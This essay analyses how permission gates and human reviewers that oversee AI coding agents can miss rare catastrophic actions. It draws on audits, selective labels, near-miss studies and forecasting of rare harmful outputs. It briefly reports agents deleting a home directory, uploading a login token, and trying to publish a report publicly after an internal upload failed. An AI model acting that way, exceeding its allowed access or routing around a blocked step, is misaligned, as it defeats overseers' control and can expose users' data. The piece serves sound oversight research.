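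When the gate is relaxed, fewer actions reach the reviewer, so there are fewer chances to catch a dangerous one. Actions that skip review can't add denials to the record, and any harm they do may also go unrecorded. If the designer tracks denials per thousand actions, relaxing the gate lowers that rate further, which makes the change seem right and may lead the rule to relax the gate again.

Growing fatigue would also produce the falling correction rate that Weber and Taneja's promotion rule requires. Claude Code's figures are ambiguous in the same way. Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% in an earlier post and the newer figure is 97%, so the denial rate has more than halved. Better models, less attentive users or a different mix of users could each explain the change, and some people who dislike prompts may have turned them off.

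A low denial rate is useful evidence about the value of the current reviews. Suppose 8% of software installations are bad, and a tired reviewer catches half of them. After 200 reviews, the designer with the Beta(1, 19) prior would expect to see eight denials and estimate a rate of 9/220, or about 4.1%. That is below the 5% break-even rate, so the gate stops requiring reviews. This decision is correct for this reviewer, because each $1 review prevents only 80 cents of repairs on average. But each unreviewed installation costs an average of $1.60 in repairs, so a reviewer who caught every bad installation would still be worth paying for. The company should therefore try to improve its reviews before ending them.

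Relaxing the gate could make reviewers more attentive, since they would have fewer prompts to answer. It would help most if it removed prompts about harmless actions and kept those about dangerous ones. If the company could remove 99% of the harmless prompts and keep all ten catastrophic ones, the catastrophic share would rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%. That is still very rare, and the game's players found only 27% of illegal items when the rate was below 0.15%. The company would also need to know which prompts were harmless, and a tired reviewer's approvals are poor evidence of that.

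### Planting dangerous actions

A company can break this loop by measuring the catch rate directly. It creates dangerous requests, mixes them with real ones and counts how many of the dangerous ones the reviewer stops. Anthropic did this once for its study, but airports do it routinely. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a stored image of a gun, bomb or other threat to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener gets immediate feedback, and the software records the share of planted threats that the screener finds. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum to take extra training and pass a test before they return to work.

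A company can measure the catch rate much faster by planting harmful commands. With about 100 planted commands in each of two periods, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5%. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary prompts involved a harmful command, and the reviewer still denied harmless actions as often as before, the same fall would lower the denial rate by only 12 per million. Detecting that from ordinary denials would take over a billion prompts per period. It would therefore be sensible not to count a run of approvals as evidence of safety unless the reviewer had also caught most of the planted commands.

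The tests can also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked people to search for letters that rarely appeared, and added extra trials that always contained a target and were followed by feedback. In an experiment with 32 people, this raised detection of the real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common. That could explain why feedback on planted targets improves detection, while feedback on every decision, which mostly confirms that nothing was there, worsens it.

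But the benefit depends on what the tests contain. When people searched for both a T and an O, and all the planted targets were Ts, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. A company that plants only deletion commands might therefore make its reviewers better at noticing deletions but not data leaks. The catch rate it measures would also apply only to deletions. Planted trials made up a sixth to a quarter of all trials in these experiments, far more than most companies would want to add to their reviewers' work.

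Tests also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images with planted threats. The screeners judged about a third to have visible flaws or to show an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners at their airport found 88% of planted threats. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The figures come from different settings, so the gap can't be attributed to unrealistic images alone, but a high score on planted images doesn't guarantee that screeners will find real weapons.

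Realistic tests are especially hard to write for an agent's actions. To stop the command that erased Matt Shumer's home directory, a reviewer would have had to notice that one variable had the wrong value. Whoever writes the test commands has to think of such mistakes in advance. If the mistakes in the tests are easier to notice than real ones, the measured catch rate will be too high.

Even perfect tests show only how often a reviewer stops a dangerous action, not how often the agent proposes one. Once the company knows what share of dangerous actions its reviewers catch, it can estimate how many the agent proposed by dividing the number caught by that share. But when reviewers have caught none, dividing by that share also multiplies the uncertainty. To show that the agent proposes dangerous actions at a rate below 1 in 10 million, a company whose reviewer catches 13.6% of them needs about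 220 million reviews without a catch, compared with 30 million for a perfect reviewer.

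## What does a gate never learn about the actions it blocks or lets through?

Even a reviewer who catches every planted command can judge only the actions the gate sends for review. A gate that learns from overrides selects those actions, so its past decisions affect which evidence it gets later.

| | A person reviews the action | Nobody reviews the action |
|---|---|---|
| **The action goes ahead** | The log has an approval, and any harm may show up later | The log has no human verdict, and any harm may show up later |
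| **The action does not go ahead** | The log has a denial, but nobody sees whether the action would have done harm | The log has no verdict and no outcome |

Harm from an unreviewed action can stay hidden for a long time. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehavior, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to a computing cluster. An override count includes such a mistake only if a reviewer sees the action and refuses it.

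Override data come only from reviewed actions, which made up about 32% of all actions in Ou's simulation. The override rate therefore depends on which actions the gate sends for review. For example, if a reviewer would approve 99% of 900 routine actions and half of 100 others, a gate that sends all 1,000 for review records 59 denials, a rate of 5.9%. If the gate stops sending the routine actions, the rate rises to 50%, although neither the agent nor the reviewer has changed.

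### Apples nobody tastes

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies a learner that gets feedback only about what it accepts. The learner is given a series of apples and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake and so is discarding a good one, but only tasting reveals which kind it was. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter. People notice spam in their inbox but often don't check the messages the filter has removed, so the filter seldom gets feedback on its wrongful removals.

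The usual remedy is to taste a few apples that look bad. Imagine that only one variety is good and the learner doesn't know which. If it saw the truth after every apple, it could discard everything, make one mistake when the good variety first appeared, and accept that variety from then on. Without that feedback, it has to taste each apple with some small probability *q*. Over *T* apples it tastes up to *qT* rotten ones, and it discards the good variety about 1/*q* times before it happens to taste it. The total,

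*qT* + 1/*q*,

is smallest when *q* = 1/√*T*, which gives 2√*T* mistakes. For a million apples, that is about 2,000 mistakes instead of one. Helmbold and colleagues' general bound has the same form. If a learner with full feedback tastes at most *M*<sub>+</sub> rotten apples and discards at most *M*<sub>−</sub> good ones, then their method makes an expected

*M*<sub>+</sub> + 2√(*T M*<sub>−</sub>)

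mistakes at most. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* later showed that learners can manage without random choices, though mistakes can still grow slightly faster than √*T*.

The reverse problem, in which every variety is good except one, is easy by this standard. The learner tastes everything and avoids the rotten variety after one bite. A gate that learned this way would allow every action until one destroyed the database. In the theory, this is a single mistake, no worse than blocking one harmless command, but it costs the company in the running example $10 million.

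### Bail, loans and looser gates

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) names a related difficulty. A court finds out whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them on bail. Released defendants are not a random sample, because judges release people who seem reliable, sometimes for reasons that aren't on file. A model trained on their outcomes therefore reflects the kind of person judges release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same point about human decisions in general. Similarly, thousands of successful cleanups that reviewers approved provide little evidence about the cleanups they refused.

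Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If one judge releases 90% of defendants and another releases 80% of a similar group, a researcher can start with the people the lenient judge released and have an algorithm pick the riskiest to detain until only 80% of the original group would be free. The researcher knows how everyone the lenient judge released behaved, and so can compare the algorithm's failure rate with the stricter judge's. The comparison is fair only if the two judges get similar cases, and *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) notes that the bail studies relied on courts assigning judges almost at random.

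A company could use its logs in the same way to test a stricter gate, but not a looser one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, ran into this as a graduate student advising a company that made very small loans. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed who was right. When the software would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no loan and no record. Discussing a theorem by Ben-Michael and colleagues, D'Amour shows that, without further assumptions, the range of possible differences in performance between the people and the software has width

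(1 + ℓ) × Pr(people refuse and the software would accept),

where ℓ is the cost of a wrongful refusal relative to a wrongful acceptance.

If the company's gate and reviewers now stop 30,000 actions a year, and a looser gate would allow 10,000 of them, the logs don't show how many of those 10,000 are harmful. It could be anywhere from none to all of them. Common sense narrows that range a lot, but a single catastrophic action would cost $10 million, and no one can rule that out from the logs. A randomized trial of two live systems also narrows the range, because each system lets through some actions that the other would have stopped, but on a production database this means letting the riskier system act.

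### When the gate stops asking

Ou's gate did not learn faster when it asked only about the actions it was unsure of. It judged 76.5% of decisions correctly, while a version that asked the same number of questions at random judged 78.4% correctly. The gap is small compared with the variation between runs, so it is only weak evidence that random asking is better. Ou suspected that an abrupt change in the simulated reviewer's standards might have caused the result and repeated the test without one. Random asking still did better, at 83.9% to 80.6%.

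Ou's explanation is that once the gate becomes confident about a kind of action, it never checks that kind with the reviewer again. If its estimate was wrong, or the reviewer has since changed their mind, no new answer corrects the estimate. Giving old answers less weight doesn't by itself make the gate ask new questions. Ou suggests choosing questions by how much information they should provide, with an allowance for forgetting, but has not tested this.

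A gate can get stuck at too loose a setting. Suppose an agent uploads reports to a shared folder, and the reviewer approves the first 40 uploads. Starting from a uniform prior, the gate estimates a 41/42 chance of approval, or about 98%. That is above its 90% threshold, so it stops sending uploads for review. A month later somebody makes the folder public. The reviewer would now refuse every upload, but the gate's estimate stays at 98% because it no longer receives the reviewer's decisions.

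### When one bad result is enough

A gate can also get stuck being too strict. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call the cause the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, even a cold one. A learner that repeats what worked and avoids what didn't will discover that it has overrated an option, because it keeps trying that option. If an unlucky start makes it underrate a good option, it stops trying that option and doesn't discover the mistake.

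Suppose a gate blocks any kind of command whose estimated approval rate is below 40%. With a uniform prior, the estimate for a new kind of command starts at 50%, so the gate sends it to a reviewer. If the reviewer refuses, perhaps because a colleague is using the same server that afternoon, the estimate drops to 1/3 and the gate blocks that kind of command from then on. Among 100 kinds of command that the reviewer would approve 95% of the time, about five would be blocked after a single refusal.

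This can happen even if the learner doesn't avoid an option completely. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), an option's payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. A starting average of +1 shrinks to an expected 1/6 after the ten extra trials, while a starting average of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3 after the single one. Across many learners, the final averages have a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of them are negative. Bayesian learners avoid this bias on average, but Denrell proves that when payoffs and priors are normal, more than half of them still end up with an estimate below the prior mean.

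In these models, overrating an option is the mistake that corrects itself, because the learner keeps trying the option and seeing its payoff. But a gate that learns only from overrides gets no verdicts on the actions it allows automatically or on those it blocks, so it can stay too loose as well as too strict. Visible harm might correct a gate that is too loose, but if the action is catastrophic, the correction comes too late to prevent the loss.

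For irreversible actions, a gate stuck too strict usually does far less harm than one stuck too loose. But people work around gates that annoy them, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. One remedy is to let people review what the gate has blocked, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code tells users to do this to see which rules to add next. Another is to record what a refusal meant. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users say whether they are denying one action or ruling out a whole approach, which would have kept the busy-server denial from becoming a permanent ban. Slower learning also helps, but Denrell and March warn that it makes a learner persist longer with options that really are bad.

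### A looser gate meets different actions

Relaxing a gate also changes what people ask the agent to do and what the agent tries. Researchers study this kind of feedback as performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses Perdomo and colleagues' notation *D*(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people use a model with settings θ. A designer who measures a catastrophe rate under a strict setting measures it on *D*(strict), but the relaxed gate will receive cases from *D*(loose).

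Suppose 1% of the agent's actions touch production systems, and 1 in 1,000 of those is catastrophic, which gives the company's base rate of 1 in 100,000. After the company relaxes the gate, engineers find the agent more convenient and give it more production work, until 5% of its actions touch production systems. Still, 1 in 1,000 of those actions is catastrophic, so the base rate is now 1 in 20,000, and the expected number of catastrophes in a million unreviewed actions rises from 10 to 50.

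Some evidence from practice supports this. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users gave Claude Code more autonomy, and suggests that they may also have set it more ambitious tasks. When an upload to an internal drive failed at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and the classifier stopped it. Agents also adapt to obstacles in this way, so after a gate blocks one route, the next proposal may be more dangerous.

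Reviewers' decisions can also change with the gate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised the same simulated day, in which an agent proposed seven actions that went beyond its task. People who reviewed every action by hand allowed 40.3% of these. A second group, for whom a model handled some of the other actions but passed on these seven, allowed 46.1%. A third group first wrote rules about when the agent should ask them, and then allowed 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their rules sent them. For permanently deleting an old timesheet, the three groups' approval rates were 35%, 36% and 59%.

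Yan cautions that the 66.8% isn't directly comparable, because the third group's rules determined which prompts the group saw. But even counting the actions those rules blocked, 60% of the overreaching actions in that group went ahead. A denial rate measured under one design is therefore a poor predictor of the rate under another.

A designer can measure and adjust again after each change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a cycle in which retraining a model on the new cases shifts the cases again. A few rounds may be enough for misfiled emails, but for catastrophic actions the designer would need another 30 million clean actions for each new setting.

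### Random audits

The standard answer to these problems is to have a reviewer check a random sample of the actions the gate would otherwise allow. This keeps providing evidence about actions the gate is confident about, and it works well for common mistakes. If a reviewer would refuse 2% of a million allowed actions, a 1% audit costs $10,000 and finds about 200 of them, which puts the true share between about 1.7% and 2.3%. With 50 uploads a week to the public folder, the same audit would check one about every two weeks. The gate's estimate would take four refusals, or about eight weeks, to fall below 90%, so it would be better for a person to act on the first refusal.

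The sample has to be random. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with its classifier covered only flagged sessions, and found serious harm in 6.3% of the manual ones and 2.4% of the classifier ones. If Anthropic's safety systems flagged, say, 1% of all manual sessions and 3% of all classifier sessions, those harmful sessions would be 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all classifier sessions, so the classifier would have the higher rate. Neither figure would include harm in unflagged sessions.

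Catastrophic actions are too rare for a small audit to find. With ten a year among the company's million actions, a 1% audit includes an expected

10 × 0.01 = 0.1

of them a year, or one in ten years. On average, 99 others would go ahead before the reviewer saw one, at a cost of $990 million. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop one about every 74 years. Clean audits would be no more informative. A year of them puts the upper bound on the catastrophe rate at 1 in 3,300, and reaching the break-even rate of 1 in 10 million would take 3,000 years.

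The company can get more from the same $10,000 by auditing some actions more heavily than others. Suppose 20,000 of the million actions touch production data, and nine of the ten catastrophic ones are among them. A perfect reviewer who checks a random half of those 20,000 would stop four or five catastrophes a year. This only works if the company knows in advance which kinds of actions are riskiest. The tenth catastrophic action is among the 980,000 that look routine, such as a cleanup of temporary folders, and this audit would never check it.

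## Can near-misses supply the missing evidence?

A company learns very little from an audit that catches one catastrophic action in ten years, but near-misses are more common. For every database that an agent permanently destroys, there may be dozens that survive because a backup works, the agent lacks a permission or a colleague notices in time. Those near-misses could stand in for the catastrophes that are too rare to count, but only if people recognize them as warnings and know how often such events end in catastrophe.

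### A lucky escape looks like a success

Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found that hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Foam had also broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle many times before Columbia was lost in 2003. Each time the crew came home, and NASA, the US space agency, grew used to both problems.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near-miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near-miss about the same as the one who succeeded, but rated the one who failed significantly differently, even though only chance separated the near-miss from the failure.

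In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier course. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data, and one group also read about earlier near-misses. People who knew about near-misses tended to choose the riskier course. They felt safer but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so giving a reviewer the correct probability may not undo the effect.

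Expertise doesn't seem to stop near-misses from making people less cautious. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, asked people whether they would buy flood insurance for a new home in a hurricane-prone area. According to ASIS International's *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011), about 100 MBA students and people with an interest in risk took part. One group learned nothing about past storms, another learned of a near-miss the year before, and a third learned of near-misses in each of the past three seasons. People who knew about near-misses, including those with a special interest in risk, were less likely to say they would buy insurance.

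The way a near-miss is described affects how people respond to it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards and fewer precautions than people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

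But an alarming near-miss story may only cancel the false reassurance that a harmless one gives. In an experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who heard about a harmless near-miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard about one with visible damage or about none. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, reads the research in the column *Interpreting near misses* (2014) as showing that people who hear an alarming near-miss story take about as many precautions as people who hear no story. A company that circulates reports of its agent's lucky escapes could therefore make its reviewers less careful, and on Sandman's reading, the best it could hope for is to leave them as careful as before.

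Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, and real behavior can differ. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about whether to leave.

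Organizations can also learn from near-misses under some conditions. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* summarizes research on American airlines between 1990 and 2007. The airlines learned from near-misses in recognized categories that had already caused accidents, but tended to neglect other kinds. In March 2000, the pilots of a Southwest Airlines jet used a steep, fast approach to Burbank, California, that had worked before. The jet landed too fast, crashed through a metal fence at the end of the runway and stopped near a gas station. A company that learned the way the airlines did would study its agents' file deletions closely, because some have already destroyed data, but would overlook a new kind of mistake until it had destroyed data too.

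A learner that records "approved, no harm" as a success makes this error automatically, because its rule treats luck as good performance. Suppose a gate starts with the Beta(1, 19) prior from the software installation example, and the reviewer approves the next 30 actions. One of them would have wiped a production database, but the network connection dropped before the command arrived. The gate counts 30 successes, and its estimate of the share of bad actions falls from 5% to 1/50, or 2%. Counting the near-miss as a failure would have given 2/50, or 4%.

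### Rare losses that people never meet

Reviewers can underrate a danger even without a near-miss, because they haven't encountered it themselves. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Israel choices between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of each gamble's outcomes and probabilities. The other half saw two unlabeled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its results before choosing one to play for money.

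One of the six problems resembles the company's choice between paying for reviews and risking a catastrophe. Participants could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among those who read the description, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by sampling. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

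Sampling was free, but the students stopped after a median of 15 draws, or about seven from each button. Someone who draws seven times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a large loss has a 48% chance of never seeing that loss. Averaged over the problems, 78% of the sampling group saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied.

These students may have been reasoning sensibly from unlucky samples rather than misjudging rare events. In 2006 Craig Fox and Liat Hadar reanalyzed the choices using the frequencies each student had seen, and found that the choices fit the usual pattern for choices from descriptions. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), which covers more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people, supports much of this explanation. Small samples were the largest cause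 of the gap. But some of the gap remained when the samples were large enough to remove nearly all the sampling error, so experience seems to affect choices in other ways too.

For a gate, sampling error is the more serious problem because it affects even an algorithm with perfect arithmetic. A student needed only a few dozen draws for a good chance of seeing a loss that had a 10% probability, whereas an agent's reviewer would need to see 69,000 actions for an even chance of seeing a catastrophic one. Telling reviewers about a rare outcome can help. In a later experiment, people who had never drawn a rare outcome but knew it was possible gave it about as much weight as people who had drawn it. A permission prompt could likewise show the worst thing a command might do. An algorithm that learns from frequencies gets no such help unless its designer puts the catastrophe into the prior.

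### The factor that near-miss counts leave out

Suppose now that the company recognizes every near-miss and records it correctly. Let *m* be the share of actions that lead to a dangerous event, meaning either a near-miss or a catastrophe, and let *q* be the chance that a dangerous event ends in catastrophe. The catastrophe rate is then

*p* = *m* × *q*.

If the company's agent causes 1,000 dangerous events in a million actions, *m* is 1 in 1,000. Counting that many events gives *m* to within about 6%. The true catastrophe rate is 1 in 100,000, so *q* is 1 in 100. But the company doesn't know *q*, and any percentage error in its guess produces the same percentage error in its estimate of the catastrophe rate.

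| Assumed chance that a dangerous event ends in catastrophe | Implied catastrophe rate | Implied loss a year without review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the true chance) | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | $1 million |

This agent is so dangerous that a tenfold error in *q* wouldn't change the decision to keep reviewing, but it could for an agent that causes fewer dangerous events. Suppose another agent causes only 50 a year and *q* is still 1 in 100. The company should then expect half a catastrophe a year, at a cost of $5 million. A designer who thinks *q* is 1 in 1,000 would expect to lose only $500,000 and would stop the $1 million of reviews. Counting near-misses more carefully would not reveal the mistake.

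The company might try to estimate *q* from the same record. Suppose a different agent has 1,000 near-misses in a million actions and no catastrophe. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on *q* is 3/1,000. The bound on the catastrophe rate is then

(1,000 / 1,000,000) × (3 / 1,000) = 3 / 1,000,000.

This is the same result that a million clean actions would have given if nobody had recorded any near-misses. The number of near-misses cancels out because more of them make *m* larger and the bound on *q* smaller by the same factor. Near-misses therefore add information about the catastrophe rate only if the company learns about *q* from another source, either past catastrophes or a model of how an event could have become one.

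The cancellation also settles part of a disagreement that Sandman describes. Safety professionals believe they know roughly how many near-misses there are for each accident, so they take more near-misses to mean an accident is more likely. Other people have no such ratio in mind. If workers have "almost exploded the tank" hundreds of times and it has never exploded, these people reasonably conclude that the events were not so close to disaster. That conclusion is right about each event, but it is no reason to think the total risk is low, because the hundreds of events also show that the tank is often in danger. People who don't know the ratio should be neither more nor less worried because of the near-misses.

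When *q* is stable, counts of near-misses give an early warning of change. If a new version of the agent raised the rate of dangerous events from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, the company would notice within a few thousand actions. If it relied on catastrophes alone, it would see the first one only after about 10,000 actions at the new rate. But *q* may not stay stable. If the company's nightly backups stop working without anyone noticing, the agent will still try to delete things at the same rate, but each attempt will be far more likely to cause a permanent loss.

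### Fixed ratios

The simplest way to get a value for *q* is to borrow a ratio from elsewhere. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that for each major workplace injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers usually draw this famous ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top, and many have concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom will reduce the serious ones in proportion.

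Later estimates of the ratio differed. In 1969 Frank Bird, who had analyzed more than a million accident reports for another insurer, proposed 600 near-misses for each serious injury. If the company applied Heinrich's ratio to its 1,000 dangerous events, it would expect about 3.3 catastrophes a year, and with Bird's ratio it would expect about 1.7. The true number in the example is ten. There is no reason to expect ratios from twentieth-century factory accidents to give a closer match.

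There is also evidence that serious and minor accidents don't rise and fall together. In US government statistics, the rate of reported nonfatal injuries at work has fallen much faster since the early 1990s than the rate of deaths. Some of the difference may come from companies reporting a smaller share of minor injuries, but a fixed ratio would be a poor guide in that case too. Minor and fatal accidents often have different causes, so better gloves can prevent many cuts while doing little to prevent falls from roofs. Likewise, a company could cut incidents by 90% by teaching its agent to stop misnaming files and still be just as likely to lose a database.

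Events that look identical can carry different risks in different places. Georgetown University cites a month of ground surveillance data from four American airports on how often two aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision.

| Airport | Encounters between aircraft | Within three seconds of collision | Rate per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, New York | 148,883 | 8 | 5 |
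| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9 |
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8 |
| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30 |

No aircraft collided on a taxiway at any of the four airports that month. The researchers ask whether Atlanta's 21 close calls mean that it is at greater risk or that its staff are better at keeping aircraft close together without accidents. The same question applies to Memphis, where the rate was nearly six times Kennedy's, although five events are too few to measure a rate well. The counts aren't enough to answer this question, because greater danger would mean a higher *m* and greater skill would mean a lower *q*.

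### Working out what else could have failed

Nuclear engineers have little choice but to calculate *q* for each event instead of using one ratio for all of them, because severe reactor accidents are extremely rare. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* defines a near-miss at an American reactor as an event that raises the risk of core damage enough for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to send an inspection team. This definition depends on how much protection the reactor lost, so an event can qualify even if nothing dramatic happened.

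The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor program estimates how likely such events were to lead to core damage. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to trace each way in which the remaining equipment and operators could also have failed. The NRC calls an event a precursor if the resulting conditional probability of core damage is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor lid and left only a thin steel lining. The lining held and nobody was hurt, but the NRC's analysts later estimated the added risk of core damage at about 6 in 1,000.

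A company could analyze its agent's near-misses in the same way. Suppose the agent tries to delete the production database, and three safeguards stand in the way. A classifier misses 11% of such commands, a permission check fails one time in ten, and the backup fails to restore the data one time in 50. If these failures are independent, the chance that an attempt ends in catastrophe is

0.11 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.00022,

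or about 1 in 4,500. With 100 attempts a year, the company should expect 0.022 catastrophes, or a loss of $220,000. That is less than the $1 million cost of reviewing everything.

Now suppose that whoever can delete the database can also delete its backups, as at PocketOS, where a single call deleted both. The backup no longer helps, and the chance of catastrophe per attempt rises to 0.11 × 0.1, or about 1 in 90. The same 100 attempts now imply 1.1 catastrophes and an expected loss of $11 million. The near-miss log would be identical in both cases, because the classifier stops most of the attempts either way, so telling the cases apart requires knowing how the safeguards depend on one another.

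Analyzing near-misses this way has a big advantage over counting clean actions, since the company can test each safeguard without risking a catastrophe. It can try forbidden commands on a copy of the database and practice restoring backups. If each of three safeguards passes 300 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on each failure rate is 1%. Multiplying them gives 1 in a million after only 900 tests, whereas it would take three million attempts on the complete system to show the same thing directly. (All three bounds hold together with about 86% confidence, so the product deserves a little less trust than a single bound.)

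The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, and testing them one at a time can't show whether they do. A stolen administrator password might defeat the permission check and the backup together. A strange command that the classifier mislabels might also confuse a reviewer. An analyst who overlooks a shared cause can be wrong by a factor of fifty, as in the PocketOS version of the example. The calculation also covers only the routes to disaster that someone has thought of. The NRC can check its models against decades of equipment records, but American commercial reactors have had too few core-damage accidents to confirm the final probabilities. A company would have much less experience with agents, and its systems may change every week.

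### Measuring how close an event came

Traffic engineers have a third approach, which doesn't require a list of everything that could fail. Collisions at any one intersection are rare, so they film the traffic and measure how closely vehicles miss each other. One common measure is the time between one car leaving a spot and another arriving there, which would be zero in a collision. Engineers can fit curves to the shortest gaps and extend them to zero using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest results in a sample.

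In 100,000 encounters at an intersection, 1,000 might have a gap below three seconds, 100 below two seconds and ten below one second. The count falls by nine-tenths each time the gap shortens by a second. If that pattern continues down to a gap of zero, about one encounter in 100,000 should end in a collision, so the engineers can estimate *q* before anyone has been hurt.

But the pattern may not continue. Drivers who see a car a second away brake hard, so there may be fewer collisions than the curve predicts. There may be more if most collisions involve drivers who never look and most near-misses involve drivers who look late. As with a Pareto tail, the few most extreme observations determine the estimate, and the designer has to assume a shape for the unobserved part. Traffic engineers can at least compare their forecasts with collision records from many intersections.

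An AI agent poses a more basic difficulty because a single command has no obvious gap to measure. Deleting the right folder looks the same whether the agent was certain to choose it or would have chosen the wrong one on the next attempt. A designer can find out which by giving the agent the same task many times.

### Forecasting from the ten most dangerous queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this idea to predict failures that a test set is too small to contain. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a harmless answer a thousand times and a harmful one on the next attempt. They call the probability that a query produces a particular bad behavior its elicitation probability. An ordinary test runs each query once. If the elicitation probability is 0.0003, the query will almost certainly pass,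 whereas 10,000 runs would produce about three failures and show that the probability is above zero.

The greatest danger usually comes from a few queries with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries is likely to contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues therefore forecast how bad the worst query will be. They first convert each probability *p* to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*),

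which rises as the query becomes more dangerous. Extreme-value theory suggests that, for high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line:

ln Pr(score > ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* is negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, they find the score that only 1 query in *n* should exceed, by setting the left side to ln(1/*n*), and convert that score back to a probability.

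Suppose, as an invented example, that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, and the line implies that it shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
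| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tested 1,000 of these queries once each would probably see no failures. But according to the forecast, a million queries would include one that fails about one time in 15.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They used a version of Claude that lacked the usual refusal training to write 100,000 queries for each, and measured how two Claude models and their untuned base versions responded. For most experiments, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, which takes much less compute than sampling repeatedly. Then they made forecasts from small random subsets of the queries and compared them with the results for the rest.

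Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, based on only 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of cases. Over all combinations of test and deployment size, the figure was 72%. The forecasts tended to be too high, which is the better error for a safety test, but they still understated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

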